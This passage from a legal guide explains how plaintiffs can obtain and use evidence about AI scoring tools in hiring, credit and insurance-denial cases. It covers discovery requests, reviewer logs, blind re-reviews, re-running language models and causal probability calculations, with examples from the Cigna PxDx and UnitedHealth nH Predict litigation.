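Neither 2026 ruling depended on trade secrets, but developers often raise them. In federal court, trade secrets are not automatically protected from discovery. Rule 26 lets a judge block disclosure or permit it only in a specified way, and judges usually permit it with restrictions if the material is important enough to the case.

Courts use protective orders to limit who can see the disclosed material and what they can do with it. The strictest category is often for outside lawyers and approved experts only, so a plaintiff may never see the evidence about her own score. Under the Northern District of California's model order for highly sensitive cases, reviewers read source code on a secured computer with no internet access and can print only limited portions. Inspection under these conditions is slow and expensive, and an individual plaintiff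 may not be able to afford an expert.

A plaintiff should work out what she could learn from the code before she fights to get it. The 58-year-old applicant in the earlier example lost eight points because of the year and place of her degree. If a programmer wrote that deduction as a rule, an expert could find it in a few lines of code or in the tool's settings. If a model learned it from old hiring decisions, the code would show how the developer trained and ran the model, but the deduction would come from a very large set of learned numbers, and no expert could find it just by reading them.

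Test access would be more useful to her. An expert could run her application through the same version of the system twice, with and without the degree information, and compare the scores. Rule 34 allows a party to test and sample data, so this request is reasonable even where a judge would refuse access to the code.

A developer may object that unlimited queries would let an expert copy the model, or that the version in question is no longer running. The judge can limit the copying risk by capping the number of queries or having the developer's staff submit the files while the expert watches. A missing version is a more serious obstacle, because results from a newer model may be little help in explaining the old score. Test access also has to include the deployer's settings, because a developer's standard demonstration account may have a different cut-off or none.

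Documentation is the better source when the dispute is about the tool's purpose or place in the process. UnitedHealth argued that its records on how staff used nH Predict would show what the tool was, what information went into it and whether it had replaced physicians. The argument succeeded as to the code, but Judge Elkins did not limit the families to documents about use. Plaintiffs have reason to seek more than those, because an early design document may show what the company hoped the tool would do, while a training manual describes what it told its staff to do.

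Code is worth inspecting when the parties disagree about a specific step the software carried out. It might show whether a date of birth reached the model, whether a "low" label automatically changed an application's status, or whether a log entry marked "viewed" meant a person had opened the file. A request limited to one of those steps is much easier to defend as proportional than a request for all the code.

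### A model request list

In Lokken, requests about a particular tool, period and group of staff mostly succeeded, while requests about the whole business mostly failed. A plaintiff should therefore replace "the tool" and "the decision" in the list below with names and dates specific to her claim. She can send the requests to a party under Rule 34 or put them in a subpoena to a company she hasn't sued. If the developer hosts the deployer's records, she should ask the deployer to authorise an export.

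| Request | Fact it would help prove | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Records showing which AI features and versions were active for the decision, with dates | The deployer used the tool | Developer; deployer for its own settings |
| Every score, rank, label or text that the tool produced about the plaintiff, with times | The tool produced an output before the decision | Deployer, through the developer if it hosts the data |
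| The cut-offs, filters, sort order and screening questions in force that day, and who set them | The output, or else the deployer's own rule, led to the refusal | Deployer |
| The full history of the plaintiff's file, including views, status changes and the accounts that made them | A person opened the file before the decision, or nobody did | Deployer, through the developer if it hosts the data |
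| Copies of the screens that reviewers saw | The output reached the reviewer | Developer for the design; deployer for its set-up |
| The reviewer's name, notes and messages about the plaintiff | The reviewer considered other information | Deployer |
| Training, targets, evaluations and discipline relating to use of the tool | The deployer expected reviewers to follow the output | Deployer |
| Outputs and decisions for a random sample of cases, without names | Decisions usually matched the outputs | Deployer |
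| Decisions from before the deployer adopted the tool, and from units that never used it | Results changed when the tool arrived | Deployer |
| Design goals, contracts, sales presentations and projected savings | The companies meant the tool to replace human judgment, or only to assist it | Developer for the design; deployer for its reasons for buying |
| Minutes and reports of any internal body that reviewed the tool | The company knew how the tool was affecting decisions | Whichever company ran the review |
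| Accuracy and bias tests run for product, customer or regulatory purposes, plus a list of any tests withheld as privileged | The tool disadvantaged a group, and the company knew | Developer; deployer for its own audits |
| A limited number of test runs on the same version and settings | Changing one fact about the plaintiff changes the output | Developer, with the deployer's settings |
| Inspection of the code for one disputed step | The software rejected, hid or moved the application by itself | Developer |

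## Evidence of what the human reviewer did

Scores and logs can establish that an output reached a reviewer. The deployer will then usually argue that the reviewer, not the tool, made the decision, as UnitedHealth does in the Lokken case.

An AI system's output can matter even when a physician signs the decision. The physician may sign a denial without reading anything, or read the whole chart but let the prediction settle a close case. Signing without reading would probably break a promise that physicians make the decisions, but it wouldn't by itself prove an age discrimination claim, because a careless reviewer might have refused the same applicant without the output.

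### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute about a reviewer's speed concerns PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), a process the health insurer Cigna has used to check claims for payment. It compares the procedure a doctor billed with the diagnoses that Cigna's coverage policy accepts for that procedure. If they don't match, the claim goes to a Cigna medical director, a physician, for sign-off.

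In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients allege that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each and never opening patient files. ProPublica first reported the figures, citing documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. If the figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials.

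Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It said its medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Cigna has a point about speed, since checking a code against a list takes very little time, but if the list determines the outcome, it is hard to see what the physician contributed.

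On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Cigna's plans said that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the PxDx algorithm. Drozd held that the plan's plain language doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also let a claim proceed under a California statute that allows only licensed health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that a doctor who averages 1.2 seconds per review can't even oversee the algorithm. He had to accept the plaintiffs' figure at that stage, so the ruling doesn't establish how long the doctors took.

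Three of the six plaintiffs lost these claims because the judge found that Cigna had not used PxDx on their insurance claims. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient, and that Cigna had no such letters for those three. The three plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence of it. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits. A patient may therefore prove that the wrong decision-maker refused her insurance claim and still not get it paid. Under the timetable the parties proposed, they would still be arguing in December 2026 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

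### What each kind of record can prove

An average review time is weak evidence of how long a reviewer spent on one file. If a physician spent two minutes on one claim and approved 99 other denials with a single click, the average would be 1.2 seconds. The patient whose claim got two minutes would have a much weaker case than the other 99. A plaintiff therefore needs the records for her own file as well as the aggregate records.

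| Evidence | What it can prove | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time on file | The reviewer had too little time to read it | A file can stay open while the reviewer does something else |
| Source documents opened | The reviewer decided without looking at the résumé or chart | The reviewer may have read a copy in another system |
| Time the output appeared | The reviewer recorded a decision before seeing the output | An output that appeared first may still have had no effect |
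| Override rate | Reviewers could depart from the tool, and did | A low rate may only mean that the tool is accurate |
| Written reasons | The reviewer used facts that the output did not contain | The reasons may come from a template or from another AI tool |
| Training | The deployer told reviewers to follow the output, or to check it | Reviewers may ignore their training |
| Targets | Reviewers had a reason to follow the output or to hurry | This reviewer may have met the target easily |
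| Discipline for departing from the tool | Reviewers had something to lose by disagreeing | The reviewer may have departed from the tool for a bad reason |

These records are most useful together. If a physician cites page 212 of a chart in her written reasons, but the log shows she never opened that chart, her lawyer will have to explain where the citation came from.

Written reasons are sometimes the best evidence that a reviewer thought independently. The *Joint Motion Regarding Continued Sealing* (2026) in the Lokken case lists one patient's two-page "Medical Director Review Form," which UnitedHealth had filed under seal. Such a form helps the insurer if it discusses the patient's particular condition, but much less if the same sentences appear in hundreds of other denials.

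Templates can also serve a purpose other than recording the reviewer's thinking. In 2019 the insurer Humana changed the templates its reviewers used to communicate decisions. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a lead medical director there described some of the changes as "important for denial purposes" and as a way to help the company uphold denials on appeal.

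### Why agreement is not influence

Plaintiffs often rely on how rarely reviewers disagree with a tool. Suppose a tool recommends denial in 300 files and the reviewers deny 285 (95 percent) of them. To learn what the tool contributed, a court would need to know how many of the same files reviewers would deny if they reviewed them again without seeing the tool's output.

| | Accurate tool | Influential tool |
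|---|---|---|
| Files in which the tool recommends denial | 300 | 300 |
| Denials by reviewers who see the output | 285 | 285 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Denials in a blind re-review | 270 | 180 |
| Denials the tool added | About 15 | About 105 |

The agreement rate can't distinguish between the two tools, and neither can the override rate, which is 5 percent for both.

Even for the influential tool, these figures may not be enough to prove an individual claimant's case. The tool added 105 of the 285 denials, or 37 percent, assuming that it never led a reviewer to approve a file they would otherwise have denied. It therefore probably didn't change the result for a denied claimant picked at random. The figures alone would show that it more likely than not did so only if the blind reviewers had denied 142 files or fewer. Otherwise, a claimant needs evidence about her own file, such as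 a note that it was a close case.

How often reviewers followed the tool when it was wrong can reveal more about their review than how often they agreed with it overall. Suppose the tool misread the admission date in 40 files, every chart showed the correct date, and reviewers followed the resulting recommendation in 38 of those files. The tool's accuracy can't explain that agreement. The reviewers either missed the mistake or thought the date made no difference, and the plaintiff's lawyer can ask them which.

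High agreement between human decisions and the AI system's output is still useful evidence under tests that concern the deployer's general practice. In the SCHUFA case, for example, it mattered that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

### How UnitedHealth's staff used nH Predict

UnitedHealth's evidence about its reviewers includes sworn statements from a naviHealth vice president of clinical operations and a naviHealth senior medical director who oversees training. According to UnitedHealth Group, new medical directors receive eight to twelve weeks of training, including practice in applying Medicare's criteria.

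The company says that medical directors don't rely on nH Predict. But if the predicted discharge date appears in the file a physician opens, it may influence her even if she honestly believes it didn't. The families' lawyers should therefore ask the physicians who ended these patients' coverage what was on their screens, because the managers described only the usual procedure.

Care coordinators' referrals to physicians largely determine which patients face a possible denial, so evidence about the coordinators matters too. UnitedHealth argued that the coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because only medical directors deny coverage. But if a coordinator's evaluation depended on keeping stays close to the predicted length, she would have a reason to refer more patients around the predicted date.

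UnitedHealth offered documents to show that medical directors' pay doesn't depend on how many requests they approve or deny. That would rule out the most direct incentive, but not a daily target for the number of cases each physician completes, which could make following the prediction the easiest way to keep up.

Before May 2023, coordinators apparently used nH Predict in prior authorisation too. According to a January 2022 presentation that the Senate investigators obtained, a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, told the investigators that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions.

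### What the Senate investigators found

The 2024 report by the subcommittee's majority staff drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7 percent of prior authorisation requests for post-hospital care in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the rate rose from 1.4 to 12.6 percent. The staff called the data troubling regardless of whether predictive technology or human discretion had produced the decisions, so they did not claim to have separated the effects of the two.

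One internal test is more informative than these yearly rates, though it involved a different tool. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed staff review. Committee minutes from that April recorded faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted that clinicians still made the denials, but those who used the model denied more requests.

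This is evidence that a tool can change results even when people still make the decisions, but it doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong. According to the minutes, they resulted from evidence missed in the original reviews, and a tool that helps a nurse find a relevant page in a long chart may improve her decision. A plaintiff with a contract claim would still want to know whether the nurse read that page herself.

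In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about newer findings from the federal health department's inspector general. The company had reversed 99.7 percent of the nursing-facility admission denials that patients or their providers appealed. The reversal rate casts serious doubt on the first reviews, although people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. It doesn't show why the first reviewers went wrong; they may have followed a tool, lacked documents or applied too strict a standard.

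One figure in the same letter helps UnitedHealth. The nursing-facility denial rate was 12.9 percent in June 2024, slightly above the 2022 rate, even though coordinators had reportedly stopped using nH Predict for admissions a year earlier. If that account is correct, the tool was probably not what kept admission denials high. One month's data isn't enough to be sure, however, and staff may have kept habits they formed while using the tool. The figure also doesn't cover decisions to end a stay already under way, for which coordinators still use the tool to help schedule reviews.

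### Experiments on following AI advice

Companies rarely publish tests of their own reviewers, so expert witnesses often turn to laboratory research. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a study led from the University of Washington, Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited people online and asked them to choose three of five job candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two white and two from one other racial group, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes for each choice. They made the first without AI advice and the next three with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured one race. The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 choices across 16 occupations.

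Participants had to pick three people, so those who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. The table gives the estimated probability that they picked both white candidates for a high-paid job.

| AI advice | Probability of choosing both white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% |
| Always favours white candidates | 90% |
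| Moderately favours the other group | 25% |
| Always favours the other group | 9% |

The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked the résumés. When the AI's advice was neutral or moderately biased, participants favoured white candidates at about the same rate as the AI did.

Participants' opinions of the advice did not reliably show how much it affected them. When the advice always favoured non-white candidates for high-paid jobs, even participants who rated it as poor were 44.6 percent less likely to favour white candidates than they were without advice. A recruiter who sincerely testifies that she thought little of the tool and ignored it may therefore still have been influenced by it.

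The experiment's design probably made influence easy to detect. The qualified candidates were so similar that participants had little besides the advice to separate them, whereas a real applicant may have a licence that her rivals lack. The simulated AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the researchers left out choices that included that person, so the study doesn't measure how often people follow obviously bad advice. The participants also had no employer to answer to. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies reached conflicting results on whether people amplify or reduce an AI system's bias, and they cite research suggesting that people over-rely on AI less when a task is easy.

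An expert can use this research to challenge a deployer's claim that having a human reviewer removes a tool's bias, but it can't establish that a particular recruiter followed a particular score. About half the participants would have favoured white candidates for the high-paid jobs anyway. Assuming the advice never pushed anyone the other way, advice that always favoured white candidates accounts for only about 45 percent of the choices that matched it. The same calculation for all the conditions with the most extreme bias, including those for low-paid jobs, gives between 32 and 51 percent. On that assumption, even in an experiment with very large effects, the chance that a matching choice resulted from the advice was usually about 50 percent or lower.

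### Colorado's conditions as deposition questions

The plaintiff's lawyer can question the reviewer under oath before trial, at a deposition. The definition of "meaningful human review" in Colorado's new Act is a good outline for the questions. It requires a reviewer who has authority to approve, change or override the decision, considers the available relevant primary evidence, has training, and does not default to the output. To understand the output, the reviewer must also have enough information about its intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

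The definition applies to the reconsideration that a deployer may have to offer after an unfavourable decision, so a deployer doesn't break the Act merely because its first reviewer didn't meet the standard. The conditions are still worth asking any reviewer about, in Colorado or elsewhere.

| Condition | Questions for the reviewer | Record to compare with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Could you reject the output without asking anyone? When did you last do so, and what happened next? | Permissions, override history, evaluations |
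| Primary evidence | What did you open before you decided? Which of your reasons came from those documents? | File history, written reasons |
| Training | Who taught you to use the tool? Did they show you cases it got wrong? | Training materials and attendance records |
| No default to the output | Had you formed a view before you saw the output? What would have made you disagree with it? | Time the output appeared, drafts, notes |
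| Understanding | What does the score predict? What does it leave out? What lowered it for this person? | Developer's instructions, copies of the screens |

A lawyer questioning the reviewer will usually learn more by asking about her normal routine before showing her the log. If she has already sworn that she reads every résumé in full, a log showing that she spent nine seconds on the file is hard to explain. Many reviewers will say they don't remember the applicant, which is probably true, and can then describe only what they normally do. A reviewer may also know nothing about how management set the targets, but in federal court the plaintiff can require the company to choose a witness to testify on its behalf about subjects like that.

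A reviewer who fails every condition may still have refused someone any careful reviewer would have refused. The lawyer can ask the reviewer what she would have decided without the score, but her answer deserves little weight, because she has an interest in saying the score made no difference and, judging by the experiment, may not know whether it did.

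## Testing whether one decision would have come out differently

A reviewer can only guess what she would have decided without the system's score, but an expert can often re-run the same version of the system, with the same inputs or with inputs changed in one respect, and see what it produces. The procedure has four steps.

1. Restore the version, settings and inputs behind the disputed decision, as they stood on that day.
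2. Run the original inputs and check that the output matches the one in the log.
3. Correct or remove the disputed input, or take the output out of the decision, and leave everything else alone.
4. Apply the deployer's rule to the new result, or show the file to a reviewer, and see whether the decision changes.

Step 2 is easy to skip, but if the expert can't reproduce the original score, a different score at step 3 may come from a newer version of the system or a missing setting rather than from the corrected input.

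A test can change an input, such as a graduation year, to see whether it affected the AI system's output, or remove the output to see whether it affected the decision. The choice depends on which effect is in dispute.

### A credit score below the cut-off

Suppose a lender's system automatically declines every application that scores below 620. A borrower scored 612, and her credit file wrongly included a debt belonging to someone with a similar name. An expert reproduces the score of 612, removes the debt and gets 631. If the borrower met the lender's other rules, the error was a but-for cause of the refusal. A feature-importance explanation, which estimates how much each input contributed to a score, would be weaker evidence because it doesn't directly test whether the corrected score reaches 620.

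The expert has to correct every figure in the file that the error affects. If the system also uses the borrower's total debt, the expert must lower that figure too, or the test will describe a borrower who couldn't exist.

It is harder to say what would have happened without a score. The lender might have passed the application to an employee, or declined it because the score was missing. How the lender handled applications on days when the scoring system was down would be good evidence.

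Deleting an input can also have side effects. A résumé without a graduation year may score lower just because it looks incomplete, so an expert testing for age bias should substitute a later year and adjust the job dates to fit. Names raise a similar problem. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a screening model called JEV, adding an Asian name to a résumé lowered its rank by an average of 0.38 places, while adding a White name lowered it by 0.24. Most of the drop for Asian names therefore came from adding any name.

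### Why the same input can produce different outputs

A conventional scoring model normally gives the same data the same score every time, but large language models, which generate text and can be used to score résumés, often don't. ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output* reports that a New York judge used three computers to ask Microsoft Copilot for the value of the same investment and got $949,070, $948,209 and $951,000.

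Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then usually draws one at random, favouring the more likely ones. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service system that has a 64 percent chance of starting by looking up the order and a 20 percent chance of passing the case to a person, and everything after that choice can differ.

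A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, it always takes the most likely token, but the results can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of the remaining variation to how busy the servers are. A provider processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the software picks.

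The lab gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 outputs and "New York City" in eight. When the lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 texts were the same.

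Fixes like this one don't yet work everywhere. Qin, Du and colleagues (*Vosti*, 2026) tested the reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. On one of the two models they tried, every reproducible configuration still produced mismatches. Their own program, which comes with a formal proof, produced none. The test was very strict because it compared the models' raw numbers bit by bit, and many such mismatches would never change a decision.

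Making a model's answers reproducible also slows processing. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a reproducible answer cut the whole batch's processing speed by 56 percent. The paper suggests that this may be why reproducible modes are largely confined to debugging and verification. An expert who re-runs a decision in a reproducible mode will get the same answer every time, but if the deployer used an ordinary service, the original run could have produced a different one.

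The system may also have looked up information that has since changed. If it read an applicant's online profile in March, a new search in December may find a different page. Hydari and Iqbal propose replaying the material the system originally retrieved, which is possible only if someone stored it.

### Turning repeated runs into a frequency

When outputs vary, the expert must run the test many times and report a frequency. For example, a language model might reject an applicant's original résumé in 83 of 100 runs. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 75 and 89 percent. This shows that the rejection was typical for her résumé, but not what caused it. The expert then needs another 100 runs with the disputed input changed. If the model still rejects her 80 times, the input probably made little difference. If it rejects her 30 times, the input mattered a great deal.

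One run of each version would be almost worthless, because results vary even when the input stays the same. To measure what they call a null counterfactual, Ul Haq and colleagues scored 572 unchanged résumés seven times each. Of the five résumés with the best average scores for each job, 18.3 percent missed the top five in a typical run with GPT-6.1 Sol, and 29.6 percent did with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. When the researchers added names or demographic details, between 24.5 and 50 percent of Luna's original top five dropped out, depending on the detail. Someone who saw only the results for the altered résumés might blame the demographic details for changes that mostly happen without them.

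A second useful baseline is how often a harmless edit changes the result. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) measures how often a comparison between two candidates flips when only the presentation of their résumés changes. If a new layout changes an applicant's result as often as a new graduation year does, the test is weak evidence that age affected the result.

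A system can produce nearly the same totals from one run to the next and still decide individual cases differently, so stable totals aren't enough for a developer to show that its system is stable. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), two runs of GPT-5.4 on 1,131 research records kept 493 and 509 of them but differed on 94 individual records.

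Instability also matters most in close cases, which are often the ones people litigate. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models 500 questions from appeals that had divided the judges, putting each question to each model 20 times at temperature zero. The models, now outdated, gave conflicting answers about who should win on 10.6 to 50.4 percent of the questions. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them. A well-reasoned rejection in the log is therefore poor evidence that the model would have rejected the applicant again.

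Because of this variation, an expert often can't complete step 2 by matching the logged text exactly. *DiFR* (2025) offers a statistical alternative. The expert runs the logged input and output through a trusted copy of the model and measures how well each token fits what that model would have produced. A single token is weak evidence, so the method combines many. The method could help show that a developer used a different version from the one it named, but a log containing only a single score would provide few tokens to measure.

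### When the developer has retired the version

Lawsuits often outlast the models they concern. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, on 30 November 2026. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, along with any versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further for their own purposes). Mobley's case has already lasted much longer than either model's time in service.

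Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, so parties who know which version is in dispute should use that time to run their tests. If the model has already been retired, they should check other cloud platforms, since Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the same models. The latest version of Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature setting, so an expert who uses it has to rely on repeated runs.

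A retired model may still exist. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep every publicly released model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for as long as the company exists. It didn't promise to run the models for litigants. A court could consider ordering a limited test, but the deployer would still have to supply its own instructions and settings.

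A newer model is a poor substitute for the version used in the contested decision. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models disagreed on the final judgment for 39 percent of résumés. If nobody can restore the old version, the best remaining evidence is probably the deployer's logs of how it treated similar people.

### Blind re-review

A human reviewer can't repeat a decision under the original conditions, because she may remember the file, she knows how the case turned out, and her employer may lose money if she changes her mind. The closest substitute is a blind re-review by comparable reviewers.

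These reviewers should have the same training as the original one and work under the same rules, targets and time limits. They should get the file as it stood just before the decision, without the score or anything that reveals it, such as a red flag or a note reading "model recommends denial". Whoever runs the exercise should mix the disputed file with ordinary ones so that the reviewers can't tell which one led to a lawsuit.

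A second group should decide the same files with the output visible. Otherwise, if the blind group approves a file that the deployer refused, its reviewers may simply be more lenient or less rushed. If the second group mostly repeats the original refusals, that explanation becomes much less likely.

Testing a single file can be inconclusive. Suppose eight of ten reviewers who see the score refuse an applicant, and three of ten who don't see it refuse her. If the score had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7 percent of the time. Paying twenty reviewers to assess one applicant is already expensive, so having a smaller panel review a large sample of files may be more practical.

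The method shows what typical reviewers would do, which may not be what this reviewer would have done. If she was stricter than her colleagues, the blind group may approve applicants she would have refused anyway, and the exercise will exaggerate the tool's influence. Her decisions in files without AI output can help correct for this. The exercise can also understate the tool's influence, because reviewers who have used it for years may have learned to judge applicants in line with its scores, and hiding the score won't undo that.

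Some outputs change what is in the file as well as influencing the reviewer. If nH Predict's estimate brought a coverage check forward by a week, a new physician who doesn't see the estimate still reads the earlier chart. Without the tool, a physician would have read a chart from a week later, which may not exist because the patient had gone home. Similarly, without the ranking, a recruiter who never reached the applicant ranked 310th would have had to compare her with the others, so the panel needs their applications too.

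### The probability of necessity

Repeated runs and re-reviews produce rates, but a court has to decide one person's case. The probability of necessity links those rates to the individual case. For a benefit claimant, it is the probability that the agency would have approved her claim without the tool's "deny" output, given that the tool recommended denial and the agency denied the claim. If it is above one half, the output was more likely than not a but-for cause of the denial.

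Nobody can observe this probability directly, because the agency decided her claim only once. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how to calculate limits for it. If the files with and without a "deny" output are otherwise alike, the lower limit is:

(denial rate with the output − denial rate without it) ÷ denial rate with the output

Suppose the agency denies 70 percent of comparable files with a "deny" output and 20 percent of those without one. The lower limit is (0.70 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70, or 0.71. Out of 100 files with a "deny" output, the agency denies 70. Without the output, it would have denied about 20 of the same 100. Even if all 20 are among the 70, the output caused the other 50 denials, which are 71 percent of the 70.

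If the rates are 35 and 20 percent, the lower limit is only 0.43. The upper limit is 1 in both examples, so the second claimant's probability could be anywhere from 0.43 to 1, which leaves the question open. The probability is above 0.43 if a "deny" output sometimes made reviewers approve a claim they would otherwise have denied, perhaps by prompting them to look more closely. If that never happens, the probability is exactly 0.43, and the claimant needs other evidence to win.

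Courts have applied a similar rule in drug and chemical cases, often asking whether exposure at least doubled the risk. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites the silicone breast implant litigation, in which a federal court in California required a "doubling of the risk" to prove that an implant had caused a particular woman's illness. The 70 percent rate meets this test because it is 3.5 times the 20 percent rate, but 35 percent falls short at 1.75 times. Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative because the true probability may be higher than the formula's result.

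The formula also works for the language-model test. If the model rejects the original résumé in 83 percent of runs and the changed one in 30 percent, the lower limit is 0.64. In that test, the expert knows that the résumés were otherwise alike. When the formula is applied to an agency's past decisions, the assumption most likely to be false is that the cases were otherwise alike.

### When weaker files attract "deny" outputs

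A reasonably good tool recommends denial mostly for weak claims, which reviewers would often deny anyway. In the table, the tool's output has no effect, because reviewers deny 80 percent of weak claims and 10 percent of strong ones whatever it recommends.

| | Denials with a "deny" output | Denials without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak files | 480 of 600 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Strong files | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
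| All files | 490 of 700 (70%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |

The bottom row gives the same 70 and 20 percent as before, and therefore the same lower limit of 0.71, even though the tool changed nothing. Comparing weak files with weak files and strong with strong would show that the tool had no effect, but the agency may not have recorded what made a file weak.

Tian and Pearl's correction needs one more figure, the denial rate across all files if the system had never output "deny". A blind re-review of a random sample could estimate it. Here it is 45 percent (630 of 1,400). The expert subtracts it from the 20 percent rate and divides the difference by 35 percent, the share of all files that had both a "deny" output and a denial. The result is −0.71, and adding it to 0.71 gives zero, the right answer.

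The same bias can also hide a real effect. In Tian and Pearl's invented example of a lawsuit over a drug, 16 per 1,000 patients given the drug in an experiment died, compared with 14 per 1,000 who weren't, which suggests a probability of only 0.125 that the drug caused a given user's death. But among patients who chose for themselves whether to take it, 2 per 1,000 users and 28 per 1,000 non-users died. Combining the two sets of figures shows that every user who died would have survived without the drug, because the terminally ill patients had all avoided it. An agency's experiment on all its files can likewise understate the harm to the people its tool flags.

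Small samples are another weakness. *A Matching Based Theoretical Framework for Estimating Probability of Causation* (2018) warns that the formula is very unstable when the data change slightly. The 70 and 20 percent might come from 14 denials in 20 files and four in another 20. If two decisions in each group had gone the other way, the counts could have been 12 and six. The lower limit would then fall from 0.71 to 0.50, and the claimant would no longer have shown that the output was more likely than not the cause.

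### Two sufficient causes

The borrower who scored 612 might also have earned less than the lender's minimum income. Correcting either problem alone would not change the decision, so neither is a but-for cause, as with the two deductions for the job applicant who scored 58. The probability of necessity for the borrower's score is therefore zero.

An expert who tests only the score would report that the error made no difference, which is accurate but incomplete. A better test runs all four combinations: neither error corrected, each corrected alone, and both corrected. If the lender approves the borrower only when both are corrected, the court can see that the faulty score alone would have caused the denial of an application that met the income rule.

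Tian and Pearl measure this separately with the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that a "deny" output would have led to a denial in a file that had no such output and that the agency approved. If the files are comparable and the agency denies 70 percent of those with a "deny" output and 20 percent of those without one, this probability is at least (0.70 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or about 0.63. A high figure shows that the output is powerful, but it can't satisfy a strict but-for test. It is more useful under a motivating-factor test, where the second cause matters mainly to the employer's same-decision defence.

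The second cause also has to be one the decision-maker would have acted on. A lender can nearly always find another fault in an application once someone sues. If it approved 40 other borrowers who earned less than its stated minimum income, that minimum probably wouldn't have stopped it from approving this applicant.

### Whether group figures can settle one case

The usual objection to this kind of evidence is that it describes groups. If 50 of 70 denials happened because of the output, the other 20 claimants would have been denied anyway, yet the figure of 0.71 is the same for all 70. If they all sued on that evidence alone, they would all win. If the denial rates were instead 35 percent with the output and 20 percent without it, all 35 people denied in a group of 100 could lose their suits, even though at least 15 of them were denied benefits because of the output.

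One can reply that courts can't avoid generalising. When a physician testifies that she would have denied a claim anyway, she is also generalising from how she usually decides such claims, and her memory is less reliable than a count of her past decisions. The more-likely-than-not standard already allows for some wrong verdicts, and statistical evidence only makes their expected number visible.

This reply is convincing only if the group resembles the claimant. Suppose 80 percent of the agency's files have complete medical records. Among those, the agency denies 65 percent of files with a "deny" output and 10 percent of files without one. Among files with incomplete records, it denies 90 and 60 percent. The overall rates are still 70 and 20 percent, but the lower limit is 0.85 for a claimant with complete records and 0.33 for one without. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*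 (Kuroki 2012) shows that grouping cases by measured characteristics can narrow the limits.

Each further division leaves fewer files to compare, so at some point the expert has to stop dividing and examine the claimant's own file. If that file lacked a document that the programme always requires, the group figure would be almost irrelevant.

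## Statistical proof across many decisions

Individual applicants' files matter much less at the start of a group case. Disparate impact concerns a group, so the plaintiffs can try to prove once, for everyone, that a tool lowered the group's chances, and the court can decide later which members would have got a job. This approach suits software because one model scores every applicant, while the reasons for individual rejections are scattered among thousands of recruiters.

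### The Mobley collective

Mobley's age claim is a collective action, which people must opt into and whose members must be "similarly situated". On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they were, because all had allegedly faced the same policy, the use of Workday's AI recommendation system. She held that common evidence could show, for the whole group, whether that system disadvantages people over 40, regardless of how much weight particular employers gave its output.

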